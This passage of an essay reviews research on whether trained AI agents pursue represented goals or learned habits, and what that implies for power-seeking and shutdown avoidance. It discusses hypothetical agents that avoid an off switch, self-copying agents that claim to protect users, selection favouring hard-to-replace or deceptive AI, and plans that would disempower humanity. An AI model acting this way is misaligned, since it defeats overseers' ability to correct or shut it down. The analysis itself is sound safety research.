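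Simple rules can achieve part of this. A robot that always steps to where the coin's smell is stronger will find a coin we have moved, without storing the coin's position or comparing routes. But it gets stuck if it has to walk away from the coin to get round a wall. A second rule, to follow a wall when stuck, would get it past many walls, and a third could keep it off plates. A trained network could learn many such rules, and its behaviour would fit a goal very well for the obstacles they cover.

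To get round kinds of obstacle that its rules don't cover, an agent would need to keep track of the outcome while changing its route, and to combine that information with what it has just learned about the obstacle. A mechanism that did this would be close to a represented goal. This is a judgement about what is practical, and a network might get round such obstacles without one, in some way that nobody has thought of.

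We can therefore state instrumental convergence in purely behavioural terms, but we still need a reason to expect an agent's behaviour to keep fitting the same goal when it encounters an unfamiliar off switch. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought behavioural measures were more practical than studying a network's internals, but they accepted that knowing the algorithm a network had learned might let us identify its goals in a way that stays accurate in new situations.

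## Can heuristics for gaining resources or staying alive be learned directly?

Training can make an agent likely to collect a resource even if the agent never works out that the resource is useful. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot on a hundred different errands. On every errand, it can first pick up a spare battery, which raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%. Training strengthens whatever the network did in successful runs, so the robot becomes more likely to pick up batteries without having to compare what would happen with and without one.

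The CoinRun agent learned by a policy-gradient method. In the simplest version of such methods, the average change in a network's tendency to take an action is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (success rate with the action − success rate without it)

where *p* is the current probability of the action. If *p* is 1/2, the battery contributes 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on every errand. Turning left at the flower shop might help much more, by 60 percentage points, but only on one errand in a hundred. It contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on that errand, or 0.0015 on average. Training therefore strengthens battery collecting about 33 times as fast.

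The steps Bostrom listed are good candidates for direct learning because they help with so many goals. Survival can be learned the same way. If dying in a game forfeits all later reward, training weakens the actions that lead to death. This argument keeps the claim that Thorstad calls Goal Realization, that certain things would help with most goals, but it relies on an agent's training history instead of its reasoning.

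### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument that trained agents do not optimize for reward helps explain why such tendencies could outlast their usefulness. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Even if the robot later learned that the button causes these updates, Turner doubts that it would press the button itself, because training never strengthened any tendency to do so.

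One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, and pressing the button would be optimal. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that tries every possible action, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. A person who has never taken drugs might find them extremely rewarding, but that doesn't force the person to start.

Another objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but this isn't what most people care about.

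Turner also argues that a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish would not press the button, because it would foresee that doing so would make it care about the button instead. This is Omohundro's argument about protecting one's goals, and it applies only to an agent that has a goal and looks ahead. The point that training never strengthened button-pressing also applies to a bundle of heuristics.

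Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods without a built-in planner. A critic objected that these methods can still produce a network that plans, and that it might plan to get reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models may already be able to think about reward when reinforcement learning begins. The argument still shows that we can't assume a network will treat the steps towards a reward only as means to it. If fetching a key and opening a chest both led to the reward, training strengthens both. The argument doesn't show that trained networks lack goals or that they never aim at reward.

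### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward system. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it.

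*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a critical summary of the theory, describes how several shards might jointly determine what a network does. Each shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network turns the total scores into probabilities by the same rule as the Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man. Suppose seeing the customer's door adds 3 to the delivery robot's score for going there, and seeing a battery adds 2 to its score for fetching the battery. The robot then fetches the battery with probability *e*²/(*e*² + *e*³), or 27%. If a low-charge alarm adds another 2 to the score for fetching it, the probability rises to 73%. When no battery is in view and there is no alarm, nothing is added to the score for fetching a battery.

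According to the same summary, training first strengthens actions that lead directly to a reward. It then strengthens actions that lead to situations where the agent can take those rewarded actions, so the learned behaviour spreads backwards from the reward. At each point, the agent does what worked there before, without thinking about the final outcome. Actions that were only instrumentally valuable in training may then seem valuable in themselves to such an agent.

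Shard theory doesn't rule out represented goals, however. In its more speculative versions, an agent has a model of the world, and its shards favour plans that the model predicts will lead to particular outcomes. The shards may eventually stop conflicting and act like a single utility function. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests that an agent that plans well might unlearn its old heuristics, because they would start to interfere with its planning.

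According to the summary, it is also hard to derive testable predictions from the basic definition of a shard. Calling the useful computations in a network "shards" doesn't tell us which ones the network will learn. Training can also strengthen computations that aren't useful, since an action that happened to come just before a reward can become more likely even if it didn't contribute to the reward. Shard theory describes how a network could develop a tendency to collect resources, but we need experiments to find out whether a given network has developed one.

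### Power for its own sake

In 2024 Turner, posting as TurnTrout, applied this reasoning to power. He argued that people will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, which will reinforce whatever behaviour completes them. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. He concluded that there was "a decent chance" that agents would come to seek power for themselves and not just for their users. In another version of the post, he called this likely. In this intrinsic power-seeking, an agent gains power because training reinforced the tendency itself, not because the agent works out that power serves some further aim.

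In Turner's mild example, an agent regularly reserves slightly more computing power than it needs, as a precaution. In his dangerous one, an agent copies itself to another computer in case something happens to the original, and explains that this protects the user's interests. He stresses that an agent could do this without any long-term plan against humanity, and even if it cared about people.

The step from gaining power for the user to gaining it for the agent itself is the least certain. Suppose one agent rents a server because the job requires it, and another rents servers whenever it can. If both finish the job, they receive the same reward. Turner argues from this that ordinary feedback may fail to remove the unwanted tendency. But equal reward alone is no reason to expect training to produce the second agent rather than the first. Engineers could also make the rewards differ, for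 example by counting a leftover server as a mistake.

In a comment on the post, the writer gwern objected that intrinsic power-seeking was no different from the instrumental kind. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they would seek power in ways that didn't seem part of a larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true and should be expected of any flexible agent. He compared buying spare computing power to taking out insurance, which is sensible even if nobody can say what will go wrong. He added that deliberation has to stop somewhere. A muscle contracts when it receives a signal, but the movement still serves the person's purpose.

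Gwern is right that a reserve of computing power isn't evidence of intrinsic power-seeking. Keeping reserves can be a good policy on average, whether an agent calculated this or training selected the habit. But if more resources clearly stop being useful, an agent that collects them for the sake of a goal should stop once it recognizes this, while one that collects them out of habit should carry on, at least until more training weakens the habit.

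### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues created a situation of this kind in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking onto it. Walking onto a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up one key. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened and none for collecting keys.

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. These levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to open as many chests as possible. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

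The agent still wasted time collecting all the keys before opening the last chest. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a detour of 50 moves reduces the value of every chest opened afterwards by about 5%. Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the run on this while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe both behaviours but give no percentage for either.

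Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar environment and measured how much varied training it takes to correct the problem. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least 7 of the keys were useless. With standard training, agents kept overprioritizing keys until about 10% of the training levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, whereas 2% varied training had been enough to largely correct the CoinRun agent.

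Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why a few corrective levels may not be enough. If an agent loses half its possible reward on 1% of levels and does perfectly on the rest, its average loss is only 0.5%, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum can leave the habit that causes the loss in place.

They therefore tested methods that repeatedly select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, the most flexible method worked even if only one original training level in 100,000 had surplus keys. But when the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training in this environment. The estimates were unreliable because high scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests.

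An agent that had worked out what keys were for would stop collecting them once it had enough for the remaining chests. Collecting the rest therefore doesn't follow from sound instrumental reasoning about chests, and a simple rule such as "go to the nearest key" could produce this behavior without any plan. It isn't power-seeking in the theorems' sense either, because with three chests left, a fourth key doesn't let the agent reach any new outcome except having another key.

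The behaviour is also consistent with the agent pursuing a goal. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, took Dennett's intentional stance and described the agent's objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". A reader suggested that it might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The network could represent either objective and plan routes to achieve it. Alternatively, the agent may have aimed to open chests but learned that more keys always mean more opened chests, which was true in training. It would then have been reasoning instrumentally from a false belief.

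The agent's attempts to reach the inventory pictures don't show whether it had an internally represented goal. It may have learned only to move towards anything that looks like a key, which would explain why it pursued pictures that never opened a chest. But it would do the same if it had the goal of reaching keys and couldn't distinguish them from pictures. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned search process, and that their experiments don't demonstrate such a process.

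### How bacteria find food

Biologists understand some simple organisms well enough to avoid this ambiguity. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new, more or less random direction. It is too small to find food by comparing nutrient concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, using chemical changes to its receptors as short-term memory. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that lead to food.

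For example, suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. If we ignore the time spent tumbling, it gets a millimetre closer in about four minutes.

The bacterium keeps a record of recent concentrations, but nothing inside it represents where the food is or the outcome of getting there. It also makes a mistake much like the key collector's. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* swims towards some substances that resemble its food but that it can't use. Its receptors respond to these substances, and for its ancestors this response usually led to food.

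Natural selection can produce self-preserving behaviour in the same way. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. This can save their lives even if they have no concept of survival. But lights from buildings behind the beach can lead them inland, and many die.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection could shape AI systems. Selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, later versions inherit features of earlier ones, and some variants spread more successfully than others. AI systems vary, and developers copy and build on the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody intends this.

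Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have a feature that makes them awkward to replace. Each month, companies retire 5% of the agents with the feature and 10% of the others, then fill the gaps with copies of the agents that remain. The ratio of agents with the feature to agents without it grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, each month. After 85 months, or about seven years, half of all agents have the feature. It can spread this way without any agent foreseeing its own replacement, and it could have started as an accident that training never rewarded.

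The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders chose dogs for being friendly and obedient, and developers can likewise choose AI systems for traits people want. In the example, the awkward agents' share would shrink if companies checked for them and retired 15% of them each month. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

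Hendrycks worries that competition will make it hard for companies to choose the safer system. Which side is right depends partly on what buyers can see. They are unlikely to select against a tendency they don't notice, or one that comes with better performance. But we would have to show this for each tendency in the particular market.

### When a learned tendency applies

An agent can develop a tendency to gain resources or stay in operation without instrumental reasoning only if something in its past, usually reward, favoured that tendency. An agent whose power supply never failed in training has had no occasion to learn to protect it. When Matthew Barnett first proposed the keys-and-chests environment in 2019, he compared it to people's craving for calories, which were scarce for their ancestors. A reader pointed out that sunlight and company used to be plentiful, and that many people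 who now lack them miss them but make little effort to get more. Training can also favour the opposite tendency, since rewarding an agent for stopping on request in many different tasks may make stopping a habit.

The new situation must also resemble the old ones in the features that trigger the tendency. An agent that has learned to avoid lava in a video game has learned nothing about a person about to close the program, who never appears on its screen. More varied training could make a tendency broader. If batteries came in many shapes, the delivery robot might learn to collect anything that stores energy. But that habit still wouldn't guide it through the unfamiliar steps needed to take control of the warehouse.

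We could apply Bostrom's general claim to an agent without knowing its goals or how it was made. But to predict a learned tendency, we need to know which resources helped the agent in training, how often they helped, what they looked like, and whether collecting too many hurt its performance. If we knew this about a general-purpose agent trained on thousands of tasks, we may well have reason to expect habits such as reserving extra computing power, but we couldn't predict from this how the agent would respond to an off switch unlike anything in its training.

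## How can a goal be told from a heuristic, and what do small trained agents have?

An agent that collects batteries because it needs them and one that collects them out of habit behave alike until batteries stop being useful. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with rats. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it expects and wants the food, or because seeing the lever now triggers pressing. The usual test is to make the food unattractive, then see whether the rat still presses the lever.

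### What rats do when the food turns bad

In the original experiment, Adams and Dickinson (1981, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that after several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group for which eating and illness were not paired. The rats made ill after eating also pressed the lever less when they got it back.

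The lever produced no pellets during this final test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. As *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) points out, any difference should therefore reflect what they had learned before the test. They had to combine two separate pieces of knowledge, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are bad. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, accordingly count an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it.

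Long training can change the result. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data from an experiment in which animals had earned either 120 or 360 rewards. After 120 rewards, the animals that no longer wanted the food pressed much less at the start of the test than those that still did. After 360, the gap was much smaller. Psychologists take continued pressing by animals that no longer want the food as a sign of habit.

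Habit formation also seems to depend on how predictable the rewards are, not just on how many there are. Bouton's (2021) review of his laboratory's work, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they pressed the lever less once the food had become unattractive. These rats had earned food in only about half of the tones. Other rats that could earn food in every tone, but received the same total number of rewards, did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the result is predictable. He also reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the habit hadn't erased what the rats knew about the lever.

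Continued pressing also doesn't prove that an animal is acting out of habit. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After a single bout of illness, the rats cut back on the second action, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. A rat can therefore fail the test because it hasn't fully registered that the outcome is now bad.

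The same problem affects experiments on people. Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people by long training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), 107 students pressed keys for money after either one day or three days of training, and the researchers then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most of the students adjusted their behaviour, and the length of training made no difference. Those who carried on as before were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change, so many of them may have been pursuing a reward they thought was still worth having, even though their behaviour looked habitual.

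### The same test for an off switch

To run this test on an AI system, we would have to make it useless for the system to stay on, and check that the system has this information. We would also have to stop training it, because further rewards could teach it a new response during the test.

Suppose a delivery robot always steers around a red switch on the depot floor that would turn it off. It might do so because it has a parcel to deliver and works out that it can't do that while off. It might instead value staying on for its own sake and plan accordingly. Or it might have a habit of keeping away from red switches. The table shows what each explanation predicts if we change the situation or the robot.

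| Change | Stays on to deliver the parcel | Stays on for its own sake | Habit of avoiding red switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel has arrived, and the robot knows there will be no more | stops avoiding the switch | keeps avoiding it | keeps avoiding it |
| A fallen shelf blocks the usual way around the switch | finds another way | finds another way | gets stuck or drives over the switch |
| The switch is now grey, and a sign explains what it does | avoids it | avoids it | drives over it |
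| An engineer edits the robot's internal records so that the parcel counts as delivered | stops avoiding the switch | keeps avoiding it | keeps avoiding it |

No single change separates all three explanations. If the robot keeps avoiding the switch after its last delivery, we still need the shelf or the grey switch to find out whether it values staying on or has a habit. The results can also mislead us, because a robot that plans badly may get stuck behind the shelf, and a robot with many habits may get past it if shelves often fell during training.

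Editing a robot's internal records is useful because the robot doesn't have to notice a change and draw the right conclusion. But a robot can respond to such an edit without planning, as the corridor robot with a memory slot did.

For many small networks, there is no good equivalent of making the rat ill. The CoinRun agent reacts to the current picture of the game and has no memory, so it can't learn on a separate occasion that coins are now worthless. Researchers can put an agent in a situation where a familiar object is useless, but the result can be ambiguous, as it was with the surplus keys. So they have also looked for goals and plans inside the networks.

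### A record of value that doesn't steer

A network can contain something that looks like a goal but has no influence on what the agent does. The CoinRun agent's critic, for example, estimates future reward. Its estimates help train the actor, which chooses moves, but they aren't used to choose moves after training.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different points in the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If we treated the critic as a record of the agent's goal, we would conclude that the agent wants to reach the wall at the end.

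The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through that wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value a place. This shows that we can't read an agent's goal from the part its designers built to estimate value, but it doesn't establish whether the actor has a habit or a goal. To find out whether an internal state steers an agent, we have to change the state and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

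### A network drawn to both cheese and a corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using the cheese-seeking network that Turner cited against Krakovna. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese away from the top right corner, where it had been in training, and studied about 5,000 mazes where the agent's path forked, one way leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was near the fork or near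 the corner.

If an agent plans a route and wants to arrive soon, it should care how many steps away the cheese is. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also mattered, even after they accounted for the number of steps. If two pieces of cheese are both 20 steps away, the one that looks closer on the screen attracts the agent more. We would expect this if the sight of nearby cheese triggers a response.

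But the network also tracks where the cheese is. About halfway through its calculations, it produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels with those from a run on another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, by marking where the cheese is.

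The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single number. They picked a place in the maze, raised the matching value in one channel to 5.5, and left the other 32,767 values unchanged. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and had more trouble with places far from its usual path to the corner. On the direct route to a chosen square, the agent took the right step with an average probability of about 65%. Editing all 11 channels raised this to about 70%. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

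These channels are a represented goal in the sense introduced at the start, because they stand for an outcome and changing them redirects the agent. But they may have more to do with seeing cheese than with wanting it. Mini and colleagues calculated how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted this difference, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and the effect was often the same as stopping the network from perceiving it. When they added the difference a second time, nothing changed, although a stronger desire for cheese should have made the agent pursue it more.

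They made a similar adjustment for the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. They could also strengthen the corner's pull and weaken the cheese's at the same time, which suggests the two influences are partly separate.

This network resembles the corridor robot with a memory slot, but it also tends to head for one corner. The experiments don't show that it compares routes, since the mazes had no loops and there was only one route to each place.

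### Plans in a network without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, by contrast, a player usually has to think ahead. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had played 250 million moves of a version of the game with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a planning procedure, although it processes each position three times before it moves. Networks of this type play better if they get extra time to compute, as a planner would. Complicated heuristics might produce the same effect, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

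They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To find plans, they trained simple classifiers called probes. Each probe used the network's activity for one square of the grid to predict either the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square or the direction in which it would next push a box off it. A probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it was unlikely to work out the answers by itself. As a check, they trained other probes on the picture of the board alone, and these did far worse.

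When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had flaws, such as a missing arrow. The researchers could also watch the network build several paths at once, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it replaced a short route that wouldn't have worked with a longer one. In another, it changed the planned target for a box.

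A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The CoinRun critic, for example, contained information about where rewards had been but didn't steer the agent. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans inside the Sokoban network, and were able to make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen. This is good evidence that the network uses its plans. The plans also emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

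Long training seems to have had the opposite effect here from the one it had on the lever-pressing rats, whose actions became habits. The tasks may explain the difference. A rat can press the same lever in the same way every time, but a fixed response helps little in Sokoban, where each level has a different layout. If so, we can't tell from the amount of training alone whether to expect habits or plans. We also need to know how much the task varies and whether a simple response is good enough.

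Sokoban also has a small version of instrumental convergence. Wherever the targets are, it usually helps to keep boxes out of corners, because this leaves more moves available later. An agent could learn this as a heuristic, but it would then fail on levels with a target in a corner. A planner would also generally keep boxes out of corners, but it would push one in when a target was there.

But the plans that Bush and colleagues found are about squares and boxes, so even a perfect Sokoban planner would have no more reason to protect its computer than a modern chess program does. The ability to plan gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if its plans include the possibility of shutdown.

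### Agents that do some of each

Dickinson and Pérez argue that goal-directed and habitual control run in parallel in animals, and that their effects add together. This would explain why a rat often presses a lever less for food it no longer wants but doesn't stop altogether. The maze network also combines different influences. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested may do so too, since it encoded a rough map with the goal on it and still went after useless keys.

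A mixed agent can easily mislead us. Suppose the delivery robot gives a score to driving around the switch, while driving over it always scores 0. Planning adds 3 to the score if there is still a parcel to deliver and nothing otherwise. Habit adds 2 if the switch is red. The robot turns the scores into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule, and so drives around the switch this often:

| Switch | Parcel still to deliver | No parcels left |
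|---|---|---|
| Familiar red switch | 99% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar grey switch | 95% | 50% |

With nothing left to deliver, this robot would still avoid the red switch 88% of the time. If we tested it only with that switch, we might conclude that it was acting out of habit, even though planning contributed more to its score than habit did. Testing with the grey switch would show the planning much more clearly.

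Bostrom's argument is meant to cover cases like the grey switch, where an agent has no relevant habit and has to work out that being off would prevent it from reaching its goal. The agent needs to represent an outcome, predict how being off would affect it, and choose accordingly. A represented goal like the maze network's record of the cheese is not enough on its own.

But the agent doesn't have to plan everything it does. If planning added only 0.5 to the delivery robot's score instead of 3, the robot would avoid the grey switch 62% of the time while it had a parcel to deliver, compared with 50% without planning. Represented goals, planning and heuristics can all exist in one network, and each can be weak or strong. So we should expect instrumental convergence to come in degrees too, depending on how much an agent's planning influences its actions and whether that planning covers things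 like power supplies and off switches. Nothing in the maze and Sokoban networks' training tasks depended on knowing about such things.

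## Do hard tasks make dangerous plans likely whatever the agent wants?

An agent can solve a maze without knowing anything about power supplies, but almost any way of developing a major new technology takes money, equipment and a great deal of knowledge. Some AI safety researchers conclude that when a task is hard enough, the danger comes from the plans that would accomplish it. If they are right, the danger hardly depends on what the agent wants, or on whether it has a represented goal at all.

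### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger made this argument in 2023 in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI). He asks us to imagine every plan that anyone could write down, and to draw one at random, with odds that depend on its length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

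- The feat is so hard that a successful plan usually has to build up knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, almost regardless of its aim.
- People are potential threats, because they could build a rival AI. Their bodies, food, water and air are also resources.

None of these reasons involves an agent's goals. Zack Davis similarly claimed in a group discussion that instrumental convergence "is a fact about reality" and not about AI psychology.

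The rule about length can greatly affect how likely a lethal plan is. A common rule halves a plan's probability for every extra bit of length. Suppose each lethal plan has a safe version that is identical except for ten extra bits describing precautions. The lethal version is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the safe one. If probability didn't depend on length, the two versions would be equally likely.

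Bensinger thinks that machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly drawn plans more than they resemble the plans of brilliant people, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He doesn't think that developers will literally draw plans at random. He argues that we find most plans reassuring because they are weak or because human brains produced them, and he expects neither to be true of advanced AI's plans.

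### How the AI chooses a plan

Turner, again writing as TurnTrout, replied to Bensinger and Davis in January 2026. He argued that they were claiming that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. He calls their claim success-conditioned convergence.

He argues that both claims depend on AI psychology, by which he means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including heuristics. He agrees that reality limits what any plan can achieve. Suppose he is in a hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. If he has only a few minutes, he can't eat both fruits, whatever he wants, but the hallway doesn't determine which room he will enter.

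In the same way, a list of successful plans doesn't determine which one an AI will choose. Suppose there are 1,000 plans that could complete a research project, and 990 of them are dangerous. The best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 60% chance. (These numbers are invented.)

| How the AI chooses | Chance that it chooses a dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| Takes the plan most likely to succeed | 100% |
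| Draws a plan at random | 99% |
| Draws plans at random until it finds a safe one | 0% |
| Does the same, but mistakes 1% of dangerous plans for safe ones | 50% |

Turner calls the difference in success rates, here 30 percentage points, the alignment tax. The world determines the size of the tax, but whether an AI accepts the lower success rate of a safe plan depends on the AI. Some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, have no safe plan, so the danger comes from the task itself. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses. Most tasks fall somewhere between these two cases.

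Bensinger's random draw is therefore one assumption about how AIs choose plans. An AI averse to lying would choose differently from one that hates people. Instrumental convergence also requires assumptions, such as retargetability, about which goals AIs will have and how they turn goals into plans.

Turner doesn't conclude that advanced AI would be safe. He leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. The last row of the table shows one way the number of dangerous plans could matter. This AI wants a safe plan and recognises 99% of the dangerous ones, but about ten of the 990 dangerous plans still pass its check, along with the ten safe plans. Its chance of choosing a dangerous plan is therefore about half. If it missed only one dangerous plan in a thousand,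 that chance would fall to 9%.

A commenter on Turner's essay thought that counting plans might still give a good first explanation of the danger. If someone slides a door shut between two containers of gas, we can be confident that they won't trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because hardly any arrangement is that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could do it. The commenter had no firm view on whether counting works as well for AI and dangerous plans.

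Safety training is an attempt to build something like that device, and neural networks do sometimes learn solutions that are rare among the possible ones. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024) quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits the training examples gets most other sums wrong, but trained networks get them right. So we can't infer what training will produce from what most possibilities are like, as Thorstad also argued about an agent's values. However, the network had plenty of practice at adding, and nobody can safely give an AI practice at projects where the best plan would be to disempower humanity.

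### Could heuristics do such tasks?

An AI trying to emulate a brain would meet many problems that nobody had solved before. If heuristics can't solve such problems, any AI capable of the project would have to search for solutions.

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect search when situations vary widely. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best chess and Go programs of 2019 had search built in. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without built-in search would probably have to learn something like it to play chess well, as the Sokoban network later did for Sokoban.

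They illustrate the argument with a formula. Training can tune heuristics separately for each kind of situation, or it can produce an ability to search, which works in all of them. The total optimization applied to each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Here *P* is the total training effort, *N* is the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, *x* is how much the network can search, and *f*(*x*) is the training effort needed to produce that ability. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search costs 20 units of training effort:

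| Kinds of situation (*N*) | All effort on heuristics | All effort on search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

Search is better when there are more than 20 kinds of situation. But this assumes that what works in one kind is useless in the others. If 100 programming problems are variations on ten themes, *N* is closer to 10, and heuristics score 100 while search scores 50. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and acknowledge that *N* is vaguely defined.

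They also explain why training might not find a search procedure even if it would be useful. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may not help. They thought many networks of the time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. Search becomes easier to learn if a network can save intermediate results and use them later. Language models can now do this by writing out their reasoning before they act.

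### Planning without a single fixed goal

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) is wary of inferring how an AI works from what it can do. He thinks people have a poor track record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task from the ones humans use. For example, the self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. He still expects developers to build systems that plan, because planning is so useful.

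His argument about power-seeking requires the system to engage in agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The system must also have strategic awareness, which means that its model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

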